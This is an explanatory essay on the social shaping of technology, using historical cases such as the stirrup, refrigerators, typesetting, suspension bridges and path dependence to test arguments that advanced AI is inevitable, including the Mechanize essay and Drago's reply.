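# The social shaping of technology and the claim that advanced AI is inevitable

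## What the social shaping approach argues

The social shaping of technology is an approach within science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how people make science and technology and how these and society affect each other. Its followers hold that social relations, including economic, political, military and gender relations, influence the design and direction of technologies. According to Pittinsky (2019), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman coined the name in *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)*. Their reader, MacKenzie and Wajcman's *The Social Shaping Of Technology* (1985), collected twenty-two extracts, most of them on factory machinery, household appliances and weapons. The editors complained that social scientists had studied the effects of technology without first asking what shaped it. They used "technology" to mean physical objects, what people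 do with them and what people know about them. The second edition, MacKenzie and Wajcman's *The social shaping of technology* (1999), revised and enlarged the collection. Its opening chapter, MacKenzie and Wajcman's *Introductory essay* (1999), sets out the general argument most fully.

Both editions oppose technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that this development drives social change. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026) describes this view as still dominant in computing, where it takes the form of a presumption that AI will inevitably shape the future. According to the paper, people who share this presumption can only try to moderate or delay the harm. The presumption is an inevitability claim, meaning a claim that a technology will arrive whatever people choose.

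### Two theories under one name

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on AI-risk scenarios, defines strong determinism as the view that technological development follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. This definition combines a theory of society, that changes in technology cause changes in how people live, with a theory of technology, that technology changes independently of society. MacKenzie and Wajcman, who take this distinction from the historian David Edgerton, consider the theory of society partly true and the theory of technology mistaken.

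The stirrup is their test case for the theory of society. The historian Lynn White argued that the arrival of the stirrup in Western Europe brought about feudalism, by which he meant a society under a landed aristocracy of warriors. A rider without stirrups risked falling off if he swung a sword too hard, but stirrups let horse and rider charge as a single mass. This kind of fighting required long training, armour and war horses, and only a society reorganised around an elite of mounted warriors could sustain it.

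The story fails as a simple chain of cause and effect. Even if the stirrup "caused" feudalism among the Franks, it did not do so in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. To explain the difference, a historian has to bring in other conditions, such as the decline of European trade, which left land as the only reliable source of wealth. White partly conceded this, writing that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter". According to the textbook chapter *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, two 1970 articles by D.A. Bullough and Bernard Bachrach also used primary sources to largely demolish White's case. This does little to weaken MacKenzie and Wajcman's argument, because they prefer to read the story as a parable and use the stirrup only to show where a determinist explanation goes wrong.

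They reject "hard" determinism, which leaves no room for choice, but keep a "soft" version in which technology is one cause of social change among several. They concede much less to the determinist theory of technology, which holds that technology just changes, whether by following science or of its own accord. That belief encourages people to ask how to adapt to technology and never how to shape it, which removes a large part of life from politics. *Position* (2025), which calls for AI research that starts from applications, makes the same complaint about its own field, where determinism treats the communities that AI affects as eventual adopters and gives them no part in developing it.

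This complaint explains why the mistake would matter, but it does not prove that there is a mistake. If technology did change independently of society, a passive attitude would be realistic. The proof has to come from the rest of the essay, which examines each candidate for an outside force. MacKenzie and Wajcman also do not promise that control will be easy. They warned in 1985 that a society clearly shapes its political system too, and that changing a political system is not simple.

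### Looking for the outside force

MacKenzie and Wajcman dispute the popular account that scientists discover facts and technologists apply them. They argue that before the later nineteenth century, the activities people now call science often contributed little to technology. The watermill, the spinning jenny and even the steam engine did not come from applying existing science. Science and technology have since grown much closer, but each depends on the other, and some sciences could hardly exist without the computer. Engineers also go to science for help with problems they already have, and those problems explain what engineers do at least as well as the available science does.

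Inventors mostly modify and recombine what already exists, which gives considerable support to the idea that technology drives itself. The sociologist William Ogburn and a collaborator, Dorothy Thomas, went further in 1922, arguing that an invention becomes inevitable once its components are available. Their main evidence was the large number of inventions that several people had made independently. MacKenzie and Wajcman accept that existing technology is a precondition of new technology but deny that it dictates what comes next. They borrow from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, the idea of a paradigm in the sense of an exemplar, a successful solution on which later workers model their own. People can develop an exemplar in more than one way, so if everybody develops it in the same way, that agreement also needs explaining.

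Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied technologies as systems, found that inventors concentrate on whichever component lags behind the rest. He called this component a "reverse salient", after a stretch of front line where the enemy still holds out. But a component can lag only in relation to some goal, and the goal of a commercial system is normally to cut costs and raise revenue. So when an engineer judges that a part is holding the system back, the judgement is usually economic as well as technical.

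MacKenzie and Wajcman give two replies to the objection that firms always choose the most profitable technique, so economics dictates technology and leaves no room for choice. First, the profits from an innovation lie in the future, so nobody can calculate them with certainty, and firms more plausibly look at a few options and settle for a satisfactory return. Second, even a perfect calculation would have to use prices and costs, which vary with how people organise their society.

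Soviet industry illustrates the second reply. Planners on the State Price Committee set prices, and managers earned rewards for meeting quarterly output targets. A small improvement could help a manager, but a new product that required retooling put the target at risk. In 1965 reformers tied rewards more closely to profit but left the price system largely unchanged. The most profitable products were therefore old ones whose production costs had fallen well below the official price, and innovation slowed. Managers calculated their interests sensibly throughout, but the social arrangements that set their prices and rewards differed from those in the West.

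Market prices have social origins as well. Firms introduce many machines to save labour, so the cost of labour affects which machines they want. The economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that labour cost more in nineteenth-century America than in Britain, which gave Americans more reason to look for labour-saving inventions. He attributed the higher cost partly to the frontier, where settlers largely disregarded indigenous ownership of the land. Historians still dispute his argument. MacKenzie and Wajcman add that, because employers typically pay men more than women, a machine that replaces men's work can justify a higher price than one that replaces women's. They propose this as a mechanism that deserves systematic study, but do not measure its size.

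States also shape technology directly. In France, where policy favoured employing as many people as possible, the brocade loom was still being praised in 1784 for needing twice as many workers as the plain-cloth loom. In England, which was strongly committed to labour-saving devices, this would have looked like a defect. The most important form of state influence in the essay is military sponsorship. US military funding sustained semiconductor electronics in an early period when valves were better by most commercial criteria. MacKenzie and Wajcman also grant that war and market competition can force technical change, a large concession given that they want societies to shape technology actively. Sponsors did not fully control the results, however, as the armed forces wanted smaller electronics but initially preferred a different approach from the integrated circuit, which eventually succeeded.

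### Shaping, construction and mutual constitution

MacKenzie and Wajcman chose the word "shaping" over the more popular "construction" because "construction" can also suggest something made up, and they did not want readers to conclude that there was nothing real to shape. Physical reality matters too, since a bridge can collapse regardless of what its builders believe about it.

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the word "construction" when they brought a method from the sociology of science to the study of machines. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, start from the rule that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, summarise how the approach applies to technology. It begins with "interpretive flexibility", meaning that different social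 groups see different things in the same artefact and have different ideas of what would count as a working one. The groups negotiate over the design until none of them sees a remaining problem, which Pinch and Bijker call closure. Groups can also reach closure without any engineering by redefining the problem, for example when a programmer describes a bug as a feature.

The two approaches disagree about what it means for a machine to work. For Bijker, a machine works because the relevant groups have accepted it, so the fact that it works cannot explain its success. MacKenzie and Wajcman agree that working needs an explanation, since one machine may outperform another today because more people adopted and improved it early on. But they think Bijker's formula understates the role of the material world. In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, Brey therefore classes the social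 shaping approach as "mild" constructivism, which includes nonsocial causes in its explanations and allows that technologies have properties and effects. The mild version is better for examining inevitability claims, since it lets a critic accept that AI works and still answer the claim that AI will spread for that reason.

MacKenzie and Wajcman also object to Bijker's method of identifying the relevant groups by noting every group that historical documents mention in connection with the artefact. Such documents often omit excluded groups, such as women, ethnic minorities and manual workers. Klein and Kleinman make a stronger version of the same criticism, arguing that the approach describes groups reaching agreement but does little to explain why some groups have the power to get their way. MacKenzie and Wajcman admit that they have no formula for analysing exclusion either.

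MacKenzie and Wajcman also criticised their 1985 first edition for treating social shaping mostly as the influence of social relations on artefacts. This neglected what determinism gets right, that artefacts also influence social relations. In the 1999 edition they adopted mutual constitution, the view that technology and society are made together rather than being separate spheres that act on each other. They took the argument from the primatologist Shirley Strum and the sociologist Bruno Latour. Baboons continually negotiate their roles face to face, and their societies extend no further than that. Human societies extend across continents and centuries because people also use walls, weapons, writing and agriculture to hold their relations in place. On this argument, the large-scale societies that shape technology could not exist without artefacts.

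A footnote in the essay gives a more everyday example, in which one technology helped to create a social group that then changed another. In autumn 1994 an error came to light in how Intel's new Pentium chip performed division. Similar errors in earlier chips had drawn little attention, but this time an internet newsgroup brought together scattered people who cared about them. Their criticism reached newspapers and television, and Intel had to offer free replacements and set aside $475 million. The company afterwards made more use of formal, deductive methods to develop its chips.

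Wajcman (2002), in *Addressing technological change*, held that theories of social change still mostly treated technology in a determinist way. Klein and Kleinman object to the alternative view that technology and society form a seamless web, because it leaves nobody able to tell cause from effect. They suggest looking at a given moment and asking what is affecting what, while granting that technology and society make each other over time. Testing an inevitability claim requires something similar, because the claim is about causes.

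### How designs can favour some people over others

Both editions of the reader open their selection with *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* by the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner (1980) argued that artefacts can embody arrangements of power and authority, and that a purely social theory of technology misses this because it focuses on the people who control technical things rather than on the things themselves.

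The most famous example concerns Robert Moses, the builder of New York's parkways. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography, Winner reported that Moses had the overpasses on Long Island built too low for buses, with as little as nine feet of clearance, to keep poor and Black people away from Jones Beach. Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, calls the story counterfactual. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* relays Joerges's argument that all parkways of the period had low bridges, but also reports measurements by Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, who found substantially lower clearances on Moses's Southern State Parkway than on other parkways of the time. Campanella's measurements support the claim that these bridges were unusual, but they cannot show what Moses intended.

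Winner's stronger example is the mechanical tomato harvester, whose social effects nobody planned. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, along with tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive it. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but its price of more than $50,000 meant that it suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and mechanisation eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Agricultural research had favoured large growers for decades, and the harvester continued the pattern.

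In cases like these, a different design could have had different effects. Winner thought that for some other technologies, changing the design would not change the effects. The atom bomb, for example, requires a strict chain of command under any kind of government. Winner also feared that plutonium fuel would erode civil liberties, but MacKenzie and Wajcman note that this had not happened by 1999.

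### Four things an inevitability claim can assert

Winner distinguishes the "yes or no" choice of whether to develop and adopt a technology at all from the later choice of its particular features. Interpreting a claim that a technology is inevitable requires this distinction and two others, because the claim can mean any of four things.

- It will exist. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the steamboat was not inevitable, given the boat and the steam engine.
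- It will arrive at a certain time. People often treat Moore's law, on which the number of components on a leading microchip doubles every eighteen months or so, as close to a law of nature.
- It will come in a certain order. The German chemical firm I. G. Farben and its predecessors moved from synthetic ammonia to wood alcohol and then to gasoline, in what looks like a natural sequence.
- It will take a certain form. This is what a determinist asserts by saying that the intrinsically best design will win in the end.

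The social shaping argument answers some of these claims better than others. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply to Ogburn and Thomas that apparent inventions of the same thing prove, on closer inspection, to be importantly different. This is a good reply about the form an invention takes, but some sort of steamboat may still have been bound to appear. The Soviet managers and the military backing for semiconductors show that institutions can delay a technology or bring it forward. The American firm Du Pont also made synthetic ammonia and wood alcohol but did not find the step to gasoline natural. That one case is modest evidence that the order of development can vary.

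The approach most directly explains why technologies take the form they do. American and Soviet engineers both started from the German V-2 missile and built significantly different missiles, and much of the essay's other evidence is also about why a technology took one form rather than another. The possibility of other forms matters less for a technology like Winner's bomb, where no alternative design would significantly change the politics and the decisive choice is whether to build it. If frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is a technology of that kind, showing that it could take many forms would settle little, and the dispute would return to whether it has to exist.

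## What the historical case studies show

The best evidence for social shaping comes from groups that started with the same technology and then developed it differently. If technology developed by its own logic, these groups should have ended up with similar technology. These comparisons are hard to interpret, though, because the groups usually differed in several ways at once.

### Groups that started from the same technology

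I. G. Farben and Du Pont both used hydrogenation, which combines substances with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure over a catalyst, to make ammonia and wood alcohol, but only Farben went on to make gasoline from coal. MacKenzie and Wajcman, following Hughes, therefore look beyond the chemistry and explain the difference mainly by the German state's need for raw materials that no enemy could cut off in wartime. Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, similarly says that Germany's scientists made petroleum from its plentiful coal so that the country would never run short of oil. According to the Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry*, the Nazi government later made fuel self-sufficiency a key objective and chose Farben's process as its main model.

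However, the United States had large oilfields, so Du Pont had little reason to make gasoline from coal under any government. Geology therefore explains some of the difference. Politics matters too, because a lack of oil alarms a state much more if it expects a blockade, but comparing two firms cannot separate the two causes.

The American and Soviet missile programmes started closer together, both from the German V-2. After the war the Americans had V-2s and most of the design team, while the Soviets built replicas with help from some of the designers. MacKenzie and Wajcman do not say which social factor made the two countries' later missiles different. Their example supports the claim that a successful design does not determine what comes after it, but gives little support to the further claim that social relations do. The two programmes also employed different engineers, and that alone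 could have led to different missiles.

The historian Eda Kranakis compared two designers of suspension bridges in the early nineteenth century, the American James Finley and the Frenchman Claude-Louis Navier. Although both men worked on the same type of structure in roughly the same period, their designs differed because of how each earned his living and his reputation.

Finley wanted others to pay to use his patent. STRUCTURE magazine quotes his account of a March 1808 agreement that gave his agent, John Templeman, half the money from any patent rights he sold over five years. The customers were often craftworkers with limited mathematics, so the design had to be easy to adapt to a new site. MacKenzie and Wajcman report that Finley made the sag of the chain between one-sixth and one-seventh of the span because this greatly simplified the calculations.

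*James Finley* (Sayenga, 2008) gives what looks like a different reason. By experimenting with models, Finley found that with a sag of two-thirteenths of the span, a chain could "support as much weight as it could bear". This is between one-sixth and one-seventh, and a calculation shows that the two accounts agree. A chain with span L and sag d that carries an evenly spread weight W pulls sideways on its supports with a force of WL/(8d), and each end also holds up half the weight. These forces combine to a pull of about 1.01W with a sag of one-seventh, and about 0.90W with a sag of one-sixth. A builder could therefore treat the pull on the chain as equal to the weight of the bridge without further calculation. A deeper sag would have reduced the pull further but needed taller towers and longer chains. Strength alone did not settle the choice, and convenience for the customer is a plausible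 reason for stopping where Finley did.

Navier was a salaried state engineer who wanted promotion as a mathematical scientist, in a profession that prized mathematical skill. He designed his bridge to demonstrate that engineers could apply deductive mathematics to technology. A mishap during construction exposed the project to criticism that eventually ended it. Some bridges built under Finley's patent collapsed, although Sayenga describes one in Pennsylvania that stayed in use for more than a century.

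The bridge comparison gives the most detailed evidence of the three because it connects a career to a particular ratio, but it is also the least controlled. Picon (1988) reports in *Navier and the Introduction of Suspension Bridges in France* that the technique came to France from England, so Navier was not simply developing Finley's design. The comparison also includes only one engineer from each country, which makes the influence of a national profession hard to separate from one man's preferences.

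### How the refrigerator got its hum

The first edition of MacKenzie and Wajcman's reader took its subtitle, *How the refrigerator got its hum*, from an article by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan. The hum comes from the electric motor that drives a compressor. Another kind, the absorption refrigerator, had no moving parts and needed only a small source of heat, such as a gas flame.

Wajcman (2004), in *TechnoFeminism*, summarises the history of the refrigerator as a victory of economic power over technical merit. On this account, gas and electric refrigerators worked equally well, and the gas models had advantages for consumers, but their makers lacked General Electric's money for development and marketing. Hertzmann (2016), in *The Refrigerator Revolution*, describes how General Electric used that money. In 1923 Alexander Stevenson, an engineering assistant, spent five months on a report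 of more than five hundred pages, which Hertzmann compares to a plan for dominating the market. In 1927 the company launched the "monitor-top" refrigerator, which met most of the report's design goals and proved very reliable. Electricity companies, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, sold most brands of refrigerator.

Hertzmann also gives two facts that count against Wajcman's summary. Of about a hundred companies working on mechanical refrigerators in the 1920s, 71 used compression and 22 used absorption, so General Electric joined a majority. The best-known absorption refrigerator, made by the Swedish company Electrolux, could not be repaired in the customer's home. Gas refrigerators nevertheless survived for decades. According to the National Park Service, the American firm Servel made them until it went out of business in 1957, by which time consumers wanted all-electric kitchens.

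"Equally effective" therefore seems too strong. But the compression machines of the early 1920s also broke down often, and General Electric spent years fixing them. Cowan's argument depends only on the weaker claim that a similar effort could have fixed the gas machines, which is plausible, though nobody tried on the same scale. Cowan thought many household devices had a similar history. Improbable Research's *To fail by looking at all 'failed' technology as failure* (2012) quotes her on the central vacuum cleaner, which technical experts preferred but which quickly lost ground to noisier portable models, partly because of door-to-door salesmen.

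### Gender, wages and machines

In her history of typesetting in Britain, which Wajcman summarises, Cynthia Cockburn connects the choice of a keyboard to the sex of the workers. Compositors, the men who set type for printing, used linotype machines, which cast lines of type from hot metal and had their own keyboard layout. When computerised typesetting replaced hot metal, employers chose the typewriter's QWERTY keyboard instead. Cockburn found that they did so deliberately, to devalue the men's skills and to allow lower-paid women to do the work.

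Rather than try to stop the new machines, the compositors fought for the sole right to operate them. They won, which kept unskilled women out of the trade even though the employers had changed the design. The compositors also felt that the move to the new machines threatened their masculinity, because being craftsmen was part of how they saw themselves as men. An employer with no interest in the sex of the workers might also have chosen QWERTY, since so many people could already type. The case therefore depends on Cockburn's evidence that the choice was deliberate.

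Unequal wages can have a similar influence without anyone intending it. Suppose a machine does one worker's job for five years, and an employer pays men £30,000 a year and women £24,000. Ignoring interest and running costs, the machine saves the employer £150,000 if it replaces a man but only £120,000 if it replaces a woman. If it costs £135,000, it will sell in men's trades but not in women's. MacKenzie and Wajcman proposed this mechanism. If they are right, inventors will concentrate on men's work, which somebody could test by comparing many machines across trades.

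The historian David Noble found a comparable conflict over automatic machine tools in the postwar United States, this time about class. Record playback copied the movements of a skilled machinist, while numerical control used a mathematical program that a technician wrote. According to Wajcman's summary, managers and suppliers suppressed record playback because they wanted to depend less on unionised craftworkers. Managers then found they still needed skilled machinists to run the new tools. This is strong evidence of social shaping because both designs existed and people chose between them for a reason that historians can document.

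### Does the best technology win in the end?

MacKenzie and Wajcman argue that what is best for an employer may not be best for a worker, as the typesetters' dispute illustrates. This is their response to a determinist, who could accept all of these cases but call them only delays and detours because the best technology wins in the long run. They also borrow an argument from the economist Brian Arthur that applies even when everybody agrees on what "best" means.

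Arthur's argument starts from increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology improves as more people use it, because makers and users learn from experience and engineers work on its weak points. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* recounts that the economist Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that under increasing returns a market would go to whichever firm got a good start. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) turned this idea into a model in which people choose between competing technologies.

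In an invented example, people arrive one at a time and choose technology A or B. Type R people value A at 10 and B at 8, and type S people value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for everyone who arrives later. If the first five people happen to be type R, they all choose A. The next S then values A at 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 and B at only 10, so also chooses A, which extends its lead. Four earlier adopters offset a two-point preference, so once either technology leads by more than four, everyone who arrives later chooses it.

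With ten people, five of each type, the result depends only on the order in which they arrive. A gets all ten adopters if the Rs all come first, B gets all ten if the Ss all come first, and each technology gets five if the two types alternate. According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, Arthur proved that one technology will eventually take over if people keep arriving and each newcomer is equally likely to be an R or an S. With these numbers, that takes 25 adopters on average. This lasting influence of early events is called path dependence.

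In this example neither technology is better than the other. But suppose each adopter of B adds 0.8 to its value, instead of 0.5. Five early Rs still lock the market into A, because the sixth person compares the technologies as they are at that moment. After ten adopters, A is worth 15 to an R and 13 to an S. If the same ten people had adopted B, it would have been worth 16 to an R and 18 to an S. Every later adopter would be better off if B had got the early start.

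The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that somebody would have a reason to fix this. If a rival technology is demonstrably better, or can quickly and reliably be made better, its makers can sell it below cost until it catches on, or a government can subsidise it. In the example, the maker of B could win over the sixth person, if that person is an S, with a discount just above 0.5. Arthur thought that standard taxes and subsidies could not easily undo lock-in. Both sides can be right, because the discount needed grows with each person who adopts A. If A had 25 adopters and B still had none, an S would need a discount of more than 10.5.

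MacKenzie and Wajcman concede a good deal to this criticism. The most famous supposed example of a bad technology that won is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout was developed to stop typewriter keys from sticking together. Arthur asserted that better layouts existed, but MacKenzie and Wajcman say he was wrong to, because the evidence is at best ambiguous. They also accept that people will often adopt a clearly superior alternative, but they think such clear cases are uncommon. Usually nobody knows how good a rival could become, or people disagree about which qualities matter most, and the safest course is to keep improving what they already have.

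This weaker version of path dependence is easier to defend. It explains why a technology persists without showing that another would have been better. MacKenzie and Wajcman's example is the personal computer. IBM let other firms copy the design of its machines, partly because of its history of antitrust litigation, while Apple refused to license its own. The IBM design became the standard, and Apple ended up in niche markets. People still dispute which machine was better, but IBM's legal history clearly influenced which one most people used.

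### Two cases from AI

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) makes a similar argument about AI research. In a hardware lottery, a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is the deep neural network, a program that learns from data by adjusting many layers of numbers. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept the approach until decades later.

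Hooker blames the delay largely on computers. Neural networks depend on multiplying large grids of numbers. Ordinary processors of the time worked through instructions one by one and moved data along a single narrow channel to memory, so they could not train networks with many layers. Some companies built specialised machines in the 1980s, but mostly for a rival approach, in which programmers wrote down knowledge as logical rules. AI's main programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited this approach. Then in the 2000s researchers started using graphics processors, chips for video games and animation that happened to be good at doing many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that classified cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

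This case concerns the design of AI, since hardware influenced which kind of AI researchers built, but it is better evidence about timing because neural networks arrived eventually. The social part of the explanation is the market. A new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers made chips for uses that already had paying customers, which for a long time meant video games rather than neural networks.

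Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her most recent example is capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that most researchers used. This shows that unusual ideas had become harder to try, but not that capsule networks would have outperformed other designs on better chips. Hooker also doubted in 2020 that making neural networks ever larger would keep improving results, but since then it has improved them greatly. That success does not refute the idea of a hardware lottery, because by 2020 manufacturers were already designing chips specifically for neural networks, and no rival approach had comparable help.

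Wajcman has extended her work on gender to AI. According to her London School of Economics profile, she led a project on women in data science and AI at the Alan Turing Institute from 2019 to 2025. In the abstract of a talk listed on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events site, she argued that women's under-representation in AI affects how people design the world as well as who gets the jobs, because it risks encoding and amplifying existing inequalities. The gap has a long history in computing. In *TechnoFeminism*, Wajcman reported that the number of American women with undergraduate degrees in computer science nearly halved between 1984 and 1999.

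Such figures establish who designs the systems, but not that other designers would have built them differently. Wajcman's abstract describes a risk but gives no example of a changed design. The history of photography offers stronger evidence. According to the film scholar Richard Dyer, whose work Wajcman summarises, the people who experimented with film chemistry, aperture and lighting from the mid-nineteenth century onwards assumed that they had to get the look of a white face right. This built a bias into the chemistry itself, which made it very difficult to film black and white actors together and do equal justice to both. To make an equally strong case about AI, researchers could give teams with different proportions of women the same task, data and budget, and look for differences in the systems they build.

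The microwave oven is another reason to be cautious about inferring a design from its designers. Manufacturers first sold it to men, especially single men, for reheating prepared food, and shops displayed it beside televisions and hi-fi equipment. This approach failed, and manufacturers reworked the product for housewives who still wanted to cook. Male managers and engineers had designed the oven, but women's use of it influenced what it became.

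### What selected cases leave open

MacKenzie and Wajcman acknowledge that case studies alone are unlikely to defeat determinism. One reason is that historians tend to write about a technology when people fought over it or when two groups made different choices. Cases in which everyone converged on the same machine attract less attention. Such studies can therefore prove that social relations sometimes shape technology, but not how often or how much.

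The cases are also compatible with a long-run trend towards more powerful technology in which society decides only the details. Households got mechanical refrigerators, printers got computerised typesetting, both the United States and the Soviet Union got ballistic missiles, and neural networks arrived, though late. Among the comparisons here, only Du Pont's decision not to make gasoline from coal meant going without the technology altogether, and Americans had gasoline anyway. Whether the cases seem to fit such a trend depends partly on the scale at which one looks.

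To test for such a trend, a historian would need a sample of technologies chosen regardless of how they turned out, including ones that people considered but never built. Cowan's failed machines would belong in that sample, but they would not be enough, because the gas refrigerator and the central vacuum cleaner lost to other kinds of refrigerator and vacuum cleaner. The most informative cases for an inevitability claim would be technologies that people wanted for some purpose and could have built, but did without.

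## Arguments and rhetoric that present AI as inevitable

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the view that AI is inevitable. It was written for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs. The essay discusses two cases in which people seem to have decided to do without a technology they could have had. Governments around the world stopped human cloning, and the United States nearly gave up nuclear power. The essay concludes that neither case gives much reason to think anyone could decide against advanced AI.

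Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They think that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, including AI, in the same order and in the same way, whatever anyone chooses now. They therefore treat AI as inevitable but leave its timing partly open, since they describe the one real choice as whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it.

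The argument has four steps. First, separate inventors often make the same invention at about the same time. Second, isolated societies develop similar technologies. Third, attempts to restrain a technology fail when it has no substitute. Fourth, AI that replaces workers entirely will have no substitute, so somebody will build it.

### Inventors who had the same idea

The first step repeats the argument that Ogburn and Thomas made in 1922 from their own collection of independent inventions. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that multiple discovery was the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. MacKenzie and Wajcman's reply that supposedly identical inventions often differ in important ways applies better to some of the essay's examples than to others.

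Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines in March and April 1937. Von Ohain's first engine burned hydrogen gas, while Whittle's burned liquid fuel. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. Gray described a transmitter that used a liquid, while Bell mainly described an electromagnetic one. These differences mattered to engineers and patent lawyers, but people would have had jet engines and telephones either way.

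The reply fails altogether for aluminium. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently produced the metal by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. Their method still produces the world's aluminium. Chemistry can leave so few practical options that inventors working separately arrive at the same one.

A better reply is that these inventors worked in similar societies. Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial countries with electric generators and a market for cheaper metal. The coincidence shows that neither man was indispensable, but not that a society without generators or such a market would have produced the same process. Multiple invention is therefore good evidence against crediting technology to lone geniuses, but much weaker evidence that technology develops independently of society. Lists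 of multiple inventions also leave out inventions that were possible but never made.

Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They infer from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The short gap fits their theory. But Nvidia's revenue measures spending on chips, so the availability of this computing power depended on earlier decisions about what to build and buy.

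In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, the entrepreneur Luke Drago gives other examples of such decisions. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. Drago believes choices like these brought general AI decades closer. He can't measure the effect, but the examples show people investing in AI before it made commercial sense.

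### The wheel in Mesoamerica

When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, hereditary nobles and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which any society facing that problem will eventually find. They list the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently.

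Drago points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica knew about the wheel but used it only on toys. They had no carts or potter's wheels. The Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, and carried goods along them without wheels. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals suited to pulling carts. Drago objects that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas, which can pull carts, but used them as pack animals.

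The case refutes the claim that useful technologies appear almost spontaneously once people have what they need to make them. It is less clear whether it shows people making a choice. If the lack of animals explains the missing carts, the cause was physical, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. If Drago is right about wheelbarrows, the cause was probably social, but he does not identify it or show that anybody considered carts and rejected them.

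### Technologies that nothing else can replace

Barnett and colleagues think nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power could do the same job at a similar cost. They consider nuclear weapons a better test. Nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. The essay gives three more examples of failed restraint:

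- Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism.
- Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad.
- In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

In all three examples the technology already existed, so they show how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading, but not that its invention was inevitable. The same is true of nuclear weapons, because the first bomb came before any international effort to limit them.

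Human cloning is the essay's only case where people stopped before anyone had developed the technology. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation and would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage. This is a reasonable answer, since people can easily give up something that offers them little. But it leaves the essay without any case where people tried and failed to prevent a highly advantageous technology from being built.

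Drago's best objection concerns substitutes. For a long time nothing could compete with fossil fuels on price. Governments subsidised renewable energy anyway, manufacturers learned from experience, and the price fell until it could compete. Arthur described this process of increasing returns, but here governments started it deliberately. Whether a technology has a substitute can therefore depend on what people decided to fund years earlier.

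Drago wants investors and engineers to do the same for AI that assists workers, so that it can compete with AI that replaces them. This may be harder than it was for energy, where solar power only had to become cheaper because its electricity is the same as coal's. Barnett and colleagues argue that assistance has a built-in limit. In their example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

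Drago admits that assistive AI may not stay competitive on every task. Part of his case also rested on how unreliable AI agents were in 2025, and they have since become much more capable. But the cleaning example compares what machines could do and leaves out their cost. Whether a hotel buys the robots depends partly on cleaners' wages, which have social causes, as MacKenzie and Wajcman argued about earlier labour-saving machines. If robots eventually cost less than any wage a person could live on, wages would no longer affect the hotel's decision, and the law would be the main thing that still could.

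Drago also calls the whole argument unfalsifiable. Whenever people do without a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say that it did not offer a decisive advantage. The criticism is only partly fair, because they describe such an advantage as a quick and overwhelming economic or military gain that nothing else provides, and somebody could apply that test to a technology in advance. But they set no deadline. If governments banned AI that replaces workers and the ban held for fifty years, Barnett and colleagues could still call it a delay.

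### Hastening the inevitable

Because Barnett and colleagues accept that delay is possible, they need a separate argument that full automation should come sooner. They predict great material abundance and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize has since argued that redistribution would share the wealth widely, but redistribution depends on political choices that the technology does not guarantee.

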